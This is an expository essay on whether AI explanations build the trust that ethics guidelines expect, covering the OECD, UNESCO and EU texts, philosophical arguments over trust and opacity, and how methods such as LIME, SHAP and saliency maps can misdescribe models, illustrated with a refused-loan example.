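# Whether AI explanations deliver the trust that ethics principles expect of them

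## What ethics principles promise about explanation and trust

Explainable AI is the field of research and practice that aims to explain why an AI system produced a particular output, or how the system works in general. When a programmer writes rules by hand, anyone who can read the code can find the rule that decided a case. Machine learning makes explanation harder because the system stores what it learns from data as thousands or even billions of numbers, and even its developers usually cannot tell from these numbers why it produced a particular output. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies nevertheless use such systems in decisions about people.

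Since the late 2010s, governments, international organisations, companies and research institutes have published statements of principle on the ethical use of AI, nearly all of which include transparency or explainability. One reason is that an explanation can help a person contest a decision or an auditor find discrimination. Another, which recurs across the statements, is that people will trust an AI system if someone can explain it, and will use it if they trust it.

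### The public texts

In *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the High-Level Expert Group, an independent panel appointed by the European Commission, listed "explicability" among its four ethical principles and called it crucial for building and keeping users' trust in AI systems. The principle means that developers should be open about what a system can do and what it is for, and that someone should be able to explain its decisions, as far as possible, to the people they affect. The group conceded that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a given output, and for such cases it recommended other measures, such as audits and records that let an investigator trace a decision. It also asked for explanations suited to the recipient, so a regulator and a patient would get different ones.

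The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, in May 2019. Ministers last revised it in May 2024, and 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, have endorsed its principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. Under the current principle 1.3, those who develop or operate AI should, "where feasible and useful", give "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output, so that the people it affects can understand it. A separate clause, without that qualification, covers the information people need to challenge an output that harms them.

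In the preamble, the OECD's Council called trust "a key enabler of digital transformation" and described the trustworthiness of AI systems as a key factor in their adoption. Principle 1.3 does not use the word "trust". *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, links trust to explanation much more directly, stating that AI cannot become a trusted technology in decision-making without sufficient explainability. One of the post's examples is a system that denies a loan.

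UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in November 2021 with a text that all 193 member states adopted, according to its short overview, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The full document, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states that transparency aims to give people appropriate information "to enable their understanding and foster trust". Decisions that have lasting effects or are hard to reverse should come with a meaningful explanation. Two other passages qualify this promise. People should have "good reason to trust" that AI can benefit them, a standard that applies to the systems and those who monitor them as much as to people's feelings. The right level of transparency also depends on context, because transparency may conflict with privacy, safety or security.

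None of these three texts is binding law, but together they are a fair sample of AI ethics principles. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) compared 36 prominent sets of AI principles and found that 94% called for transparency and explainability. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) brings together other surveys with similar findings. One found that 84 documents converged on five principles, including transparency. In another, Franzke reviewed 70 guidelines and found that transparency, privacy and accountability were dominant. Many companies have adopted the same commitment in their own principles. These counts show that guideline writers agree on which principles to include, but they are not evidence that explanations affect trust in the way those writers expect.

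*Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (Reinhardt, 2022) examined about 100 AI ethics guidelines and found that most present trust as something to build or increase. Only a few warn against blind or excessive trust. Most also value trust as a means, on the view that people must trust AI before society can enjoy its benefits. Many of the guidelines connect transparency with trust, and IBM's contains the line "we don't blindly trust those who can't explain their reasoning". But they also connect trust with nearly every other desirable goal, from safety to economic growth, and rarely address conflicts between these goals. A later summary, *Trust in AI Ethics* (Reinhardt, 2023), adds that the guidelines conflate trust with trustworthiness. People can trust untrustworthy systems and distrust trustworthy ones, so making a system trustworthy may not lead anyone to trust it.

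### The vocabulary, applied to a refused loan

Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans to predict which applicants will repay. The model puts one applicant's risk of default above the bank's limit and recommends refusal, and the loan officer turns her down. The officer is the user of the system. The applicant, who may never see the software, is the decision subject, the person about whom the system decides or helps to decide.

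An explanation is any information that a person receives about why the system produced its output or how it works in general. In the OECD's *Algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2025), an algorithm is explainable if someone can explain its outcomes so that a person understands them. Transparency is a broader and looser term. According to the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, it means first of all disclosing that AI is in use. The bank could therefore be transparent by telling the applicant that software assessed her, without explaining the refusal.

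The bank can make its system explainable in two main ways. It can use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow the actual calculation. For example, a short scoring table could add points for steady employment and subtract points for each missed payment, and the bank would refuse applicants below a certain total. Or the bank can keep a complicated model and run a separate procedure afterwards to produce a post-hoc explanation. One common form is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, so the officer might see a large negative number beside "missed payments" and a small positive one beside "income". Another is the counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to the input would have changed the output, for example that the applicant would have got the loan with 3,000 euros less debt. If the bank used a language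 model, the officer might also see its chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before its answer.

A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. For example, the applicant's postcode might have been decisive in her score, while the explanation on the officer's screen attributes the refusal to her debts. That explanation is plausible and easy to understand, but it has low faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually did. An interpretable model avoids this problem because the calculation the person reads is the one that produced the score.

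*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and distinguishes trust from reliance, which people often confuse in everyday speech. Trust is a person's confidence in a system when the outcome is uncertain, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the observable act of following the system's advice. The two often go together, but an officer with forty files to clear by evening may follow advice that he does not trust. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, meaning that it works properly and people have good grounds to believe that it does.

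Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust or reliance matches the system's reliability. An officer can be well calibrated overall, if his confidence in the model fits its general record, or case by case, if he follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Case-by-case calibration is far harder because he has to recognise an error when it occurs.

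### Four questions inside one promise

The texts from Brussels, Paris and elsewhere rest on the claim that explainability is a suitable means of creating trust, which philosophers have since named the explainability-trust hypothesis. This claim depends on the answers to four separate questions, though it can look like a single claim about human psychology.

Researchers can test whether explanations raise trust by asking the officer and the applicant how much confidence they have in the model, with and without an explanation. If explanations raise their confidence, the promise holds in its most literal sense. But the applicant could still be deceived, because a well-written letter might reassure her about a model that treats her unfairly.

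UNESCO's phrase about good reason to trust instead concerns whether explanations make people's trust match the system's reliability. By this standard, an explanation can succeed by lowering trust. If it reveals that the postcode decided the case, and the officer stops following the model for applicants from that district, the explanation has done what a careful regulator would want, even though it would count as a failure in a survey of his confidence.

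People's opinions of a model or an explanation method can't establish whether its explanations are accurate. Researchers have to test an explanation against the model's behaviour, for instance by changing an input that supposedly mattered and checking whether the score changes. A bank officer can be entirely satisfied with an explanation that fails this test, but the applicant has more at stake. If the bank blames her debts and she spends two years paying them off, when the model was responding to her postcode, the explanation has harmed her.

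Finally, an explanation may conflict with the bank's other duties. If the bank justified the refusal by showing the applicant the files of the most similar borrowers who had defaulted, the explanation would be informative, but it would expose those borrowers' finances. UNESCO's member states acknowledged that transparency may need balancing against privacy, safety and security. Reinhardt goes further, saying that nobody can have full transparency and full privacy about the same thing at the same time.

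Almost any combination of answers to these questions is possible. An explanation may be faithful but too technical to affect anyone's trust, or unfaithful but very persuasive. Evidence on one question is therefore not enough to answer another, though public debate often treats it as if it were.

### Why the measure matters: 100 loan decisions

The difference between raising trust and calibrating it is the easiest to overlook, because the usual measurements can all improve while people get worse at spotting errors. In a hypothetical example, a bank officer reviews 100 past applications whose correct outcomes the bank knows. An AI gives him the right recommendation in 80 cases and the wrong one in 20. He can only grant or refuse each application, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision. He reviews one batch without explanations and a comparable batch with them.

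| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 60 (75%) | 70 (87.5%) |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 15 (75%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 25 points | 12.5 points |
| All advice followed (of 100) | 70 | 85 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 75 |

Without explanations, the officer makes 70 correct decisions by following right advice 60 times and rejecting wrong advice 10 times. With explanations, he makes 75. His reliance and accuracy have both gone up, so a bank that looked only at these two results would call the explanations a success.

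Yet he has become worse at telling good advice from bad. Before the explanations, he was 25 percentage points more likely to follow the AI when it was right than when it was wrong. Now the gap is 12.5 points. The explanations made all the advice more persuasive, especially the wrong advice. His score improved only because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice. If he had followed every recommendation without reading the files, the gap would have been zero, but he would have scored 80, which is better than he did with or without explanations.

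The gain in accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. If the officer behaved exactly as in the table but the AI were right in only 50 of 100 cases, he would make 62.5 correct decisions on average without explanations and about 56 with them. Explanations would neither raise nor lower his accuracy if the AI were right two times out of three. Experiments with a strong system and a weak one could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanations, even if people responded to them in the same way.

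A questionnaire would reveal none of this. The officer might rate his trust at four out of seven in the first round and six in the second. His rating would rise along with his reliance, but it could have risen just as much if he had followed ten more right answers and no more wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis make the same objection to ratings of trust and confidence, and to some behavioural measures. Eight of the 22 experiments they reviewed recorded how often people agreed with the AI, which does not distinguish agreement with good advice from agreement with bad advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, which does not show how people reached them.

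Even calibration can be judged in two ways, and here the results conflict. The officer's overall calibration has improved. The AI is right in 80% of cases, and he used to follow it in 70%, which was 10 points too few. He now follows it in 85%, which is only 5 points too many. But his case-by-case calibration has worsened, as the shrinking gap shows. A researcher who reports that explanations "improved calibration" might mean either kind, and only the case-by-case kind offers any protection to an applicant whose file contains one of the AI's errors.

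The table doesn't show whether an officer whose decision matches the AI's changed his mind or agreed from the start. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments had people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. Researchers can then calculate two shares that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023: how often people who were wrong switch to right advice, and how often people who were right keep their answer despite wrong advice. Suppose that the officer, deciding alone, would have correctly judged 50 of the 80 cases the AI gets right and 12 of the 20 it gets wrong, and that he never abandons a view the AI shares. He then accepts 10 of the AI's 30 corrections without explanations and 20 with them. But in the 12 cases where he was right and the AI was wrong, he keeps his answer 10 times without explanations and 5 times with them.

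## Philosophical arguments over whether trust needs explanation

The loan example was based on the assumption that an explanation changes how far the officer follows the model. Philosophers disagree about whether we have good reason to expect explanations to create trust, and about whether trust in a machine needs an explanation. They disagree partly because they mean different things by trust.

### Why an explanation may fail to create trust

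Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) named the explainability-trust hypothesis in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*. The group, made up of philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists at Saarland University, collected a dozen statements from the research literature that assert the hypothesis more or less outright. Other researchers were more careful and wrote only of an "appropriate" level of trust. Psychological studies had produced mixed results, so the group concluded that nobody should assume the hypothesis in its general form.

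They gave three reasons why an explanation might not raise trust. A person may already trust the system completely. The explanation may reveal a fault, in which case trust may well fall. Or the person may be unable to understand the explanation or use it to judge the system. An experiment that reports only the average change in trust can't show which of these reasons applied.

Kästner and colleagues therefore proposed that designers should aim first for trustworthiness. They define a system as trustworthy to a particular person in a particular setting if it works properly and the person would be justified in believing that it does, whether or not they actually believe it. "Works properly" is deliberately vague and covers more than the written specification. For example, a hiring system has to be fair even if nobody listed fairness as a requirement.

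The condition about grounds makes trustworthiness partly relative to the person. A new system for detecting cancer might be trustworthy for the engineer who built it but not for an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. It could become trustworthy for her, without any change to its calculations, if someone gave her good enough evidence that it works. An accurate explanation can supply such evidence. It helps a person understand the system, and this understanding can justify her belief that it works properly, whether or not she trusts it.

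The group presented this as a point about justification, not psychology, so a questionnaire about trust can't refute it. But the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the ethics guidelines. It applies only to accurate explanations, and it shows that explanation is one way to justify a belief. It doesn't show that explanation is the only way, since published test results might justify the oncologist's belief just as well.

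### Trust as relying without checking

Ferrario and Loi set a stricter test in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, a 2022 paper about doctors who use medical AI. Drawing on earlier philosophers, they define trust as willingness to rely on someone or something with little or no monitoring. A shop owner who hires a bookkeeper and then redoes every sum relies on the bookkeeper but doesn't trust him much.

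People can stop monitoring for bad reasons, such as lack of time or an attractive screen design. Ferrario and Loi therefore count only trust that rests on a justified belief in the system's trustworthiness, where the system's actual trustworthiness also causes that belief. On their account, explanation fosters trust if and only if it meets two conditions:

- it supports the user's justified belief that the system is trustworthy;
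- because of that belief, the user monitors the system less.

Four imaginary doctors illustrate that believing in a system does not always mean monitoring it less. A well-trained doctor has used the system many times, knows its typical errors and now rarely checks it, so she trusts it with good reason. An enthusiast checks just as rarely, but only because colleagues praised the system. A newcomer has no grounds for a belief either way and checks everything. A careful doctor believes the system is useful but keeps checking it because he knows it makes errors that a skilled person should catch.

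The careful doctor is the difficult case for the ethics guidelines because he is the kind of user most regulators want. Suppose he is a dermatologist and an AI disagrees with him about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. He hesitates to overrule the AI because it is, on average, more accurate than doctors with his experience. He then opens an explanation that highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's answer. These are far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement.

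The explanation was useful if it described the model correctly, but it didn't foster the doctor's trust in the AI. Reading it was a form of monitoring, so the second condition fails. Ferrario and Loi think the first condition fails as well, because explanations don't measure how reliable a system is. Tests on many cases do that. If the highlighted area had covered the lesion, he might have accepted the answer, but he would still have had to check the next patient's image.

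One objection is that developers use explanations to find and repair faults before a system reaches the clinic, which should give doctors and patients a reason to trust it. Ferrario and Loi reply that the repaired system still has to pass a test, and that the test result is then the reason to trust it. They add that nobody should consider an explainable model with limited testing more reliable than an opaque one that has succeeded in far more cases of more varied kinds. This reply works well where good test data exist, but it is weaker when a hospital's patients differ from those in the tests, because an explanation might then give the first sign of trouble.

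Explanation is more likely to foster trust if the patient is the one who trusts, and if she trusts the doctor and the AI together, a pair Ferrario and Loi call the "AI-user dyad". A doctor who understands the AI better may doubt it when it is wrong and follow it when it is right, which would make the pair more reliable. The patient would then have reason to seek fewer second opinions. The public can therefore trust AI only if it can trust some users not to trust AI completely.

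This version depends on explanations helping doctors catch errors. If they make wrong advice more persuasive, as they did for the hypothetical loan officer, the pair becomes less reliable and the patient loses her reason for trust. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* raises this problem against Ferrario and Loi, noting that explanations can increase trust whether or not it is warranted. That doesn't refute their definition, since they accept that a misguided doctor may relax his checks after seeing an explanation, and they don't count the result as justified trust. But a hospital can't assume that explanations will produce justified trust.

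### Baron, Fan and Robertson on opaque systems

In 2025 three philosophers debated in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* whether people can properly trust a system that nobody can explain. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argued that they can. He wrote that some kinds of trust plausibly require explanation, but that the kinds appropriate for AI do not. He was disputing the common claim that explanation is necessary for trust, which is stronger than the claim that explanation is a suitable way to create it.

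Baron set out the steps in an interview for ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an Australian radio programme. He began with reliance, which he thinks depends on how accurate a system is and how consistent that accuracy is across circumstances. A hospital can measure both without looking inside the system, by comparing its diagnoses with the diseases patients turn out to have. Baron thinks this holds even if explanation is impossible in principle. Someone who found an alien device in a field, and learned over time that it was very good at suggesting recipes she liked, could reasonably rely on it.

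He then turned to what he calls moderate trust. One kind is an unquestioning attitude, where a person relies on something without constantly asking whether they should. A long record of good performance seems enough to justify this attitude, which people already take to most of the technology they own. Another kind is giving a system discretion to decide on one's behalf, as a client gives a lawyer power of attorney. The person expects the system to work as it should, but if it fails, any moral blame falls on the people who made it.

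Strong trust, by contrast, involves expecting goodwill or moral commitment. A person who trusts a friend to look after her cat expects him to care that she is counting on him, so she needs some understanding of why he acts as he does. Baron accepts that this kind of trust would require explanation from an AI too. But he thinks current AI systems have no minds capable of goodwill, so trusting them in this way is a mistake.

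Others share his conclusion. *Justifiability and AI* uses the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) adds that people trust one another even though humans are opaque too. This second argument is in tension with Baron's. If people can trust a friend without knowing what goes on in his mind, then even strong trust may not need explanation, and Baron has conceded too much.

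As Robertson (2025) summarises the dispute in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Baron holds that people can appropriately trust unexplainable systems if they have enough good evidence from past performance (a sound inductive basis). Fan, who replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*, holds that opacity makes such trust inappropriate. Robertson sides with Baron, arguing that his case is stronger than Fan allows.

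Whether past performance can justify trust without an explanation depends largely on what makes an inductive basis sound. The owner of the alien device finds out at every meal whether its advice was good, and a mistake does her little harm. A bank sees whether the people it lends to repay, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its record lacks the cases that matter most to those applicants. Past performance can also fail to predict unusual errors. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway.

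These examples show that a record can be too thin to support trust, but rejecting every opaque system would require showing that no record could ever be good enough. A parallel debate about science ran into the same difficulty. Koskinen had argued that developers cannot answer for the workings of opaque systems, and that explainable AI cannot supply the reasons needed to justify those systems' outputs in public. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, disagreed on both points and added that even science done entirely by humans draws conclusions from limited evidence and can always be wrong. That is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but it leaves open whether opaque systems carry a greater risk of error.

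### Trust in the people around the system

*Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021) gives another argument for explanation, one that doesn't depend on doubts about accuracy. It treats trust as a moral relationship in which the trusted person must be competent and must also act on the other's behalf. In the paper's example, a broker earns a good return for a client by investing in coal, although she knows he is committed to fighting climate change. The client may feel betrayed despite the profit. To know whether trust is appropriate, he needs some idea of how and why the broker does her work.

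Von Eschenbach applies the same standard to AI. He accepts that Deep Patient, a neural network built from the records of 700,000 patients, predicted disease better than human doctors or simpler algorithms. But because its researchers could not say how it reached its predictions, he thinks people might rely on it but could not properly trust it. He says the same of software that courts use to predict reoffending, because equality before the law matters as well as accuracy.

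Baron's argument addresses part of this. A machine has no motives, so it makes little sense to ask whether it meant well. But people can object to its method without attributing a mind to it. The loan applicant has grounds for complaint if the model used her postcode, even if it predicts defaults accurately. Some critics of explainability respond that tests can detect discrimination without examining a model's inner workings. Buijsman attributes this argument to Krishnan, who holds that the distribution of a system's outcomes is enough to identify bias. Such statistics can show that a model disadvantages a district, but they can't show what decided one applicant's case.

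Von Eschenbach doubts that explanation methods can make complex systems clear to most people, but he doesn't conclude that society should give up on trusting AI. He proposes that trust attach to the wider socio-technical system, which includes people as well as machines. Baron largely agrees in the ABC interview. He says strong trust in designers and government agencies makes sense because they can show goodwill or a lack of it, but he insists that this is trust in people and not in the AI.

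The two positions lead to similar demands in practice. Baron discusses a person who receives a large debt notice from Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency. If the agency can tell her only that an AI calculated the amount, she has no explanation she can use to challenge the debt. So although Baron denies that trust in AI requires explanation, he still thinks the agency owes her one. He also suggests that society might be morally better off using systems that people understand, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

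### What makes a system reliable

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that trust requires at least reliability, but they disagree about how to establish that reliability. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical literature, describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or responsibility. It then compares two ways of justifying reliance, transparency and computational reliabilism.

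Transparency means showing how a system reaches its outputs. Durán and Pozzi argue that this can lead to a regress. If a separate program explains the model, people need a reason to believe that program, and checking it with another program raises the same doubt. The regress stops if a person can inspect the explanation directly, as with a short scoring table, but few advanced systems are that simple. They also point out that seeing how a system reached an answer doesn't show that the answer is right. A doctor may learn that an AI classified a mole as melanoma because the mole was large and asymmetrical, and still not know whether it is melanoma.

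Computational reliabilism, which Durán helped to develop, relies on evidence that a system usually produces sound results, without examining its inner workings. This evidence includes technical testing, the scientific knowledge that went into the system, and scrutiny by other experts. For example, after an AI system identified the drug baricitinib as a promising treatment for COVID-19, other researchers warned that it could increase herpes infections in some patients. The team behind the system then advised caution for those groups, and nobody had to examine the system's inner workings to make this correction.

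Durán and Pozzi acknowledge that the approach has problems. A system can count as reliable overall while missing one patient's cancer, and it isn't clear whether doctors may keep relying on it after that. Researchers also rarely have all the relevant evidence, so the few indicators they do have can carry too much weight. There is also disagreement about what counts as reliable. The survey describes a network that reportedly identified criminals from their facial features with 95% accuracy, and says that people could deem it reliable but could not trust it. Buijsman reads computational reliabilism more strictly, and concludes that the network would not count as reliable because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality.

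Ferrario and Loi's definition of trust as reliance without monitoring faces a related objection. Durán and Pozzi report that some philosophers call this mere reliance, because it doesn't explain why people feel betrayed when someone breaks their trust. If those critics are right, Ferrario and Loi have shown when explanation makes people monitor less, but have said little about trust.

Buijsman makes a more practical objection to the view that accuracy is enough. People usually make the final decision, so the AI's accuracy doesn't determine the accuracy of the outcome. He cites an experiment in which people judged hotel reviews no better with an 86% accurate system than without it, because they mostly kept their own answers. He concludes that people must be able to explain the final decision, and that they can do so even with an opaque system if it supports their judgement instead of replacing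 it.

### Which premises experiments could test

Experiments can help with the disagreements over facts about people and machines, but not with those over what trust is or what justifies it.

| Position | Premise it needs | What experiments could test |
|---|---|---|
| Kästner and colleagues | Accurate explanations can justify a belief that the system works | Whether explanations improve people's understanding of the system, but not how much understanding justifies the belief |
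| Ferrario and Loi, on the doctor's trust | Trust means less monitoring, and explanations don't indicate reliability | Whether doctors check less after an explanation, but not whether trust means checking less |
| Ferrario and Loi, on the patient's trust | Explanations help doctors to catch the AI's errors | Whether doctor and AI together are more accurate with explanations |
| Baron and Robertson | A good enough record can justify trust without explanation | Whether past accuracy predicts accuracy on new kinds of cases, but not how good a record must be |
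| Fan | Opacity rules out appropriate trust | How often opaque systems with good records fail unexpectedly, but not whether opacity alone disqualifies them |
| von Eschenbach | Trust depends on how and why a task is done, not just on success | Whether people lose trust in an accurate system when they learn its method, but not whether they should |

The claim about doctors catching errors is the easiest to test. Ferrario and Loi suggest measuring how accurate users' decisions are when they have explanations, how strongly users and the public believe the system is trustworthy, and how much monitoring they think it needs.

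## How post-hoc explanations are made and whether they describe the model

An explanation can help a doctor or a loan officer catch a model's errors only if it describes the model correctly. Post-hoc explanations are not guaranteed to do so, because the procedure that produces them can go wrong or can explain something other than what the reader wants to know. The best-known procedures are LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactual search.

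### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works with any model, because it only has to supply inputs and record outputs. Suppose a model sorts online posts by topic and someone wants to know why it filed one post under "atheism". LIME takes five steps:

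1. It makes thousands of copies of the post, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original post.
4. It fits a simple linear model to these results, using only a handful of words.
5. It shows the user those words, with a positive or negative number for each.

For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. It chooses the simple model $g$ that minimises $L(f, g, \pi) + \Omega(g)$, where $L$ measures how badly $g$ matches the original model $f$ on the copies, $\pi$ weights the copies by closeness, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. A user who wants a shorter explanation may therefore have to accept a worse match.

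To check faithfulness, Ribeiro and his co-authors trained readable models that used at most ten words to judge any book or DVD review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of them. But readable models are an easy test for a method that produces readable approximations. Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged that if a model behaves irregularly even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. LIME also cannot detect some kinds of behaviour. For example, greying out patches of an image will not reveal that a model recognises old photographs by their sepia tint.

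Another weakness is that the copies are random, so two runs on the same case can produce different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined this kind of uncertainty in LIME and concluded that users should not overlook it.

### SHAP and the problem of the missing input

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. The inputs are the workers. What they divide is the difference between the model's output for this case and its output when it knows nothing about the case. The method adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much each changes the output, and averages the changes over every possible order. The result for input $i$ is its Shapley value:

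$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it is given only the inputs in $S$. The bracket is the change in output when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Twenty inputs can form more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

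Suppose the bank's model uses only income and postcode, and gives the refused applicant a default risk of 0.90. The table shows the risk it estimates from the applicant's values for both inputs, one or neither, under two ways of filling in missing values.

| What the model knows | Gaps filled from all past applicants | Gaps filled from one reference borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.40 |
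| Income only | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Postcode only | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Income's share** | **0.25** | **0.15** |
| **Postcode's share** | **0.15** | **0.35** |

In the middle column, income raises the risk by 0.20 if it comes first (from 0.50 to 0.70) and by 0.30 if it comes after postcode (from 0.60 to 0.90), an average of 0.25. Postcode adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes after income, an average of 0.15. The two averages add up to the full difference of 0.40, and the bank would tell the applicant that her income was the main reason.

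Most models can't run with an input missing, so someone has to choose a replacement value. The middle column averages over the values of past applicants. The right-hand column uses the values of a single reference borrower, such as a typical customer who repaid. Income then adds 0.10 or 0.20, an average of 0.15, while postcode adds 0.30 or 0.40, an average of 0.35. The ranking has reversed, although the model, the applicant and her score are the same. Both calculations are correct, but they compare her with different people, and she couldn't work out which comparison was used from a letter that names only the "main reason".

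Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only shares of their type with three desirable properties: they add up to the output, they give nothing to an absent input, and an input's share doesn't fall when the model changes to depend on it more. But Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) pointed out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this uniqueness holds only after someone defines "absent". Researchers had defined it in many ways, with very different results.

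One popular variant, the conditional Shapley value, fills in missing inputs using data from people who resemble the applicant in the inputs already known. If poorer people cluster in her district, her postcode helps predict her income and therefore her score, so it can receive credit even if the model never uses postcodes. Sundararajan and Najmi found this effect in a simple model of diabetes progression built from the records of 442 patients. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, yet the conditional variant attributed part of the prediction to each of the seven. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a similar case, in which body mass index received high importance in a mortality model that did not use it.

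The conditional variant is still a valid way to measure how learning each fact about a person changes her expected score. But it is the wrong method for an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses postcodes, and it could lead to a false accusation.

Recent work hasn't settled what should replace a removed input. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) still treats the usual replacements as a problem to solve. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues compared eight variants on data about financial and medical risks, and none was best on every measure. Variants that concentrated on a few inputs tended to react more to tiny changes in the case. One of the study's measures of faithfulness removes inputs in order of claimed importance and records how quickly the model becomes uncertain. But this test also has to replace each removed input with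 something, so it doesn't fully avoid the same problem.

### Saliency maps and the randomised network

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image. It colours each pixel according to its importance for the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for, say, "bird" would change if a pixel changed slightly. Several methods build on this idea:

- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.
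- SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image.
- Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network and discards negative values on the way.
- GradCAM uses the gradient at a late layer of the network and produces a coarser map.

For years researchers judged such maps largely by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests that don't depend on appearance. In one, they replaced the numbers a network had learned with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and drew a new map at each stage. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. A map that stays the same in these tests can't be describing what the network learned. The experiments used a large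 network for photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed the random-number test because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed, producing almost the same map however much of the network was random. The results for Integrated Gradients were mixed. Its ranking of pixels, counting positive and negative importance separately, lost all relation to the original almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird after several stages.

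Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image tool that traces outlines without using any model. The edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to the guided backpropagation maps. The dermatologist in Ferrario and Loi's example overruled an AI because the highlighted area was far from the lesion. A method that merely traces edges could have highlighted the lesion's border whatever the AI had used, and so wrongly reassured him.

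*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed part of this result. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object, for different reasons. The study therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed this version of the test. A failure on the original test may be due as much to the images as to the method.

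Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps from a new type of image model, found that they changed when the model's parameters were randomized, and took this as a sign that the maps show what the model sees. That conclusion goes too far, because Adebayo's tests can disqualify a method, but a map that changes with the model can still be wrong about it. The 2021 study also noted that researchers generally have no correct map to compare with.

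### When the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one explanation method on the same decision, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

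The researchers then measured the conflict by applying six methods, among them LIME, a version of SHAP and the plain gradient, to models trained on records of criminal defendants, credit applications, news text and photographs. For the news model, most pairs of methods agreed on the identity and rank of fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. Results for photographs depended on whether the methods worked with patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which used patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which used single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

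Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, because they calculate different things. Suppose a simple credit model adds 0.10 to the risk for each missed payment and 0.02 for each thousand euros of debt. An applicant has two missed payments and 15,000 euros of debt, while the average applicant has 0.5 missed payments and 14,000 euros of debt. The gradient gives the two weights, 0.10 and 0.02, and ranks missed payments first. Another common method multiplies each weight by the applicant's own figure, which gives 0.20 and 0.30 and ranks debt first. The Shapley value compares her with the average applicant, which gives 0.15 and 0.02 and ranks missed payments first again. All three results correctly describe the model, but calling each of them "importance" hides how they differ.

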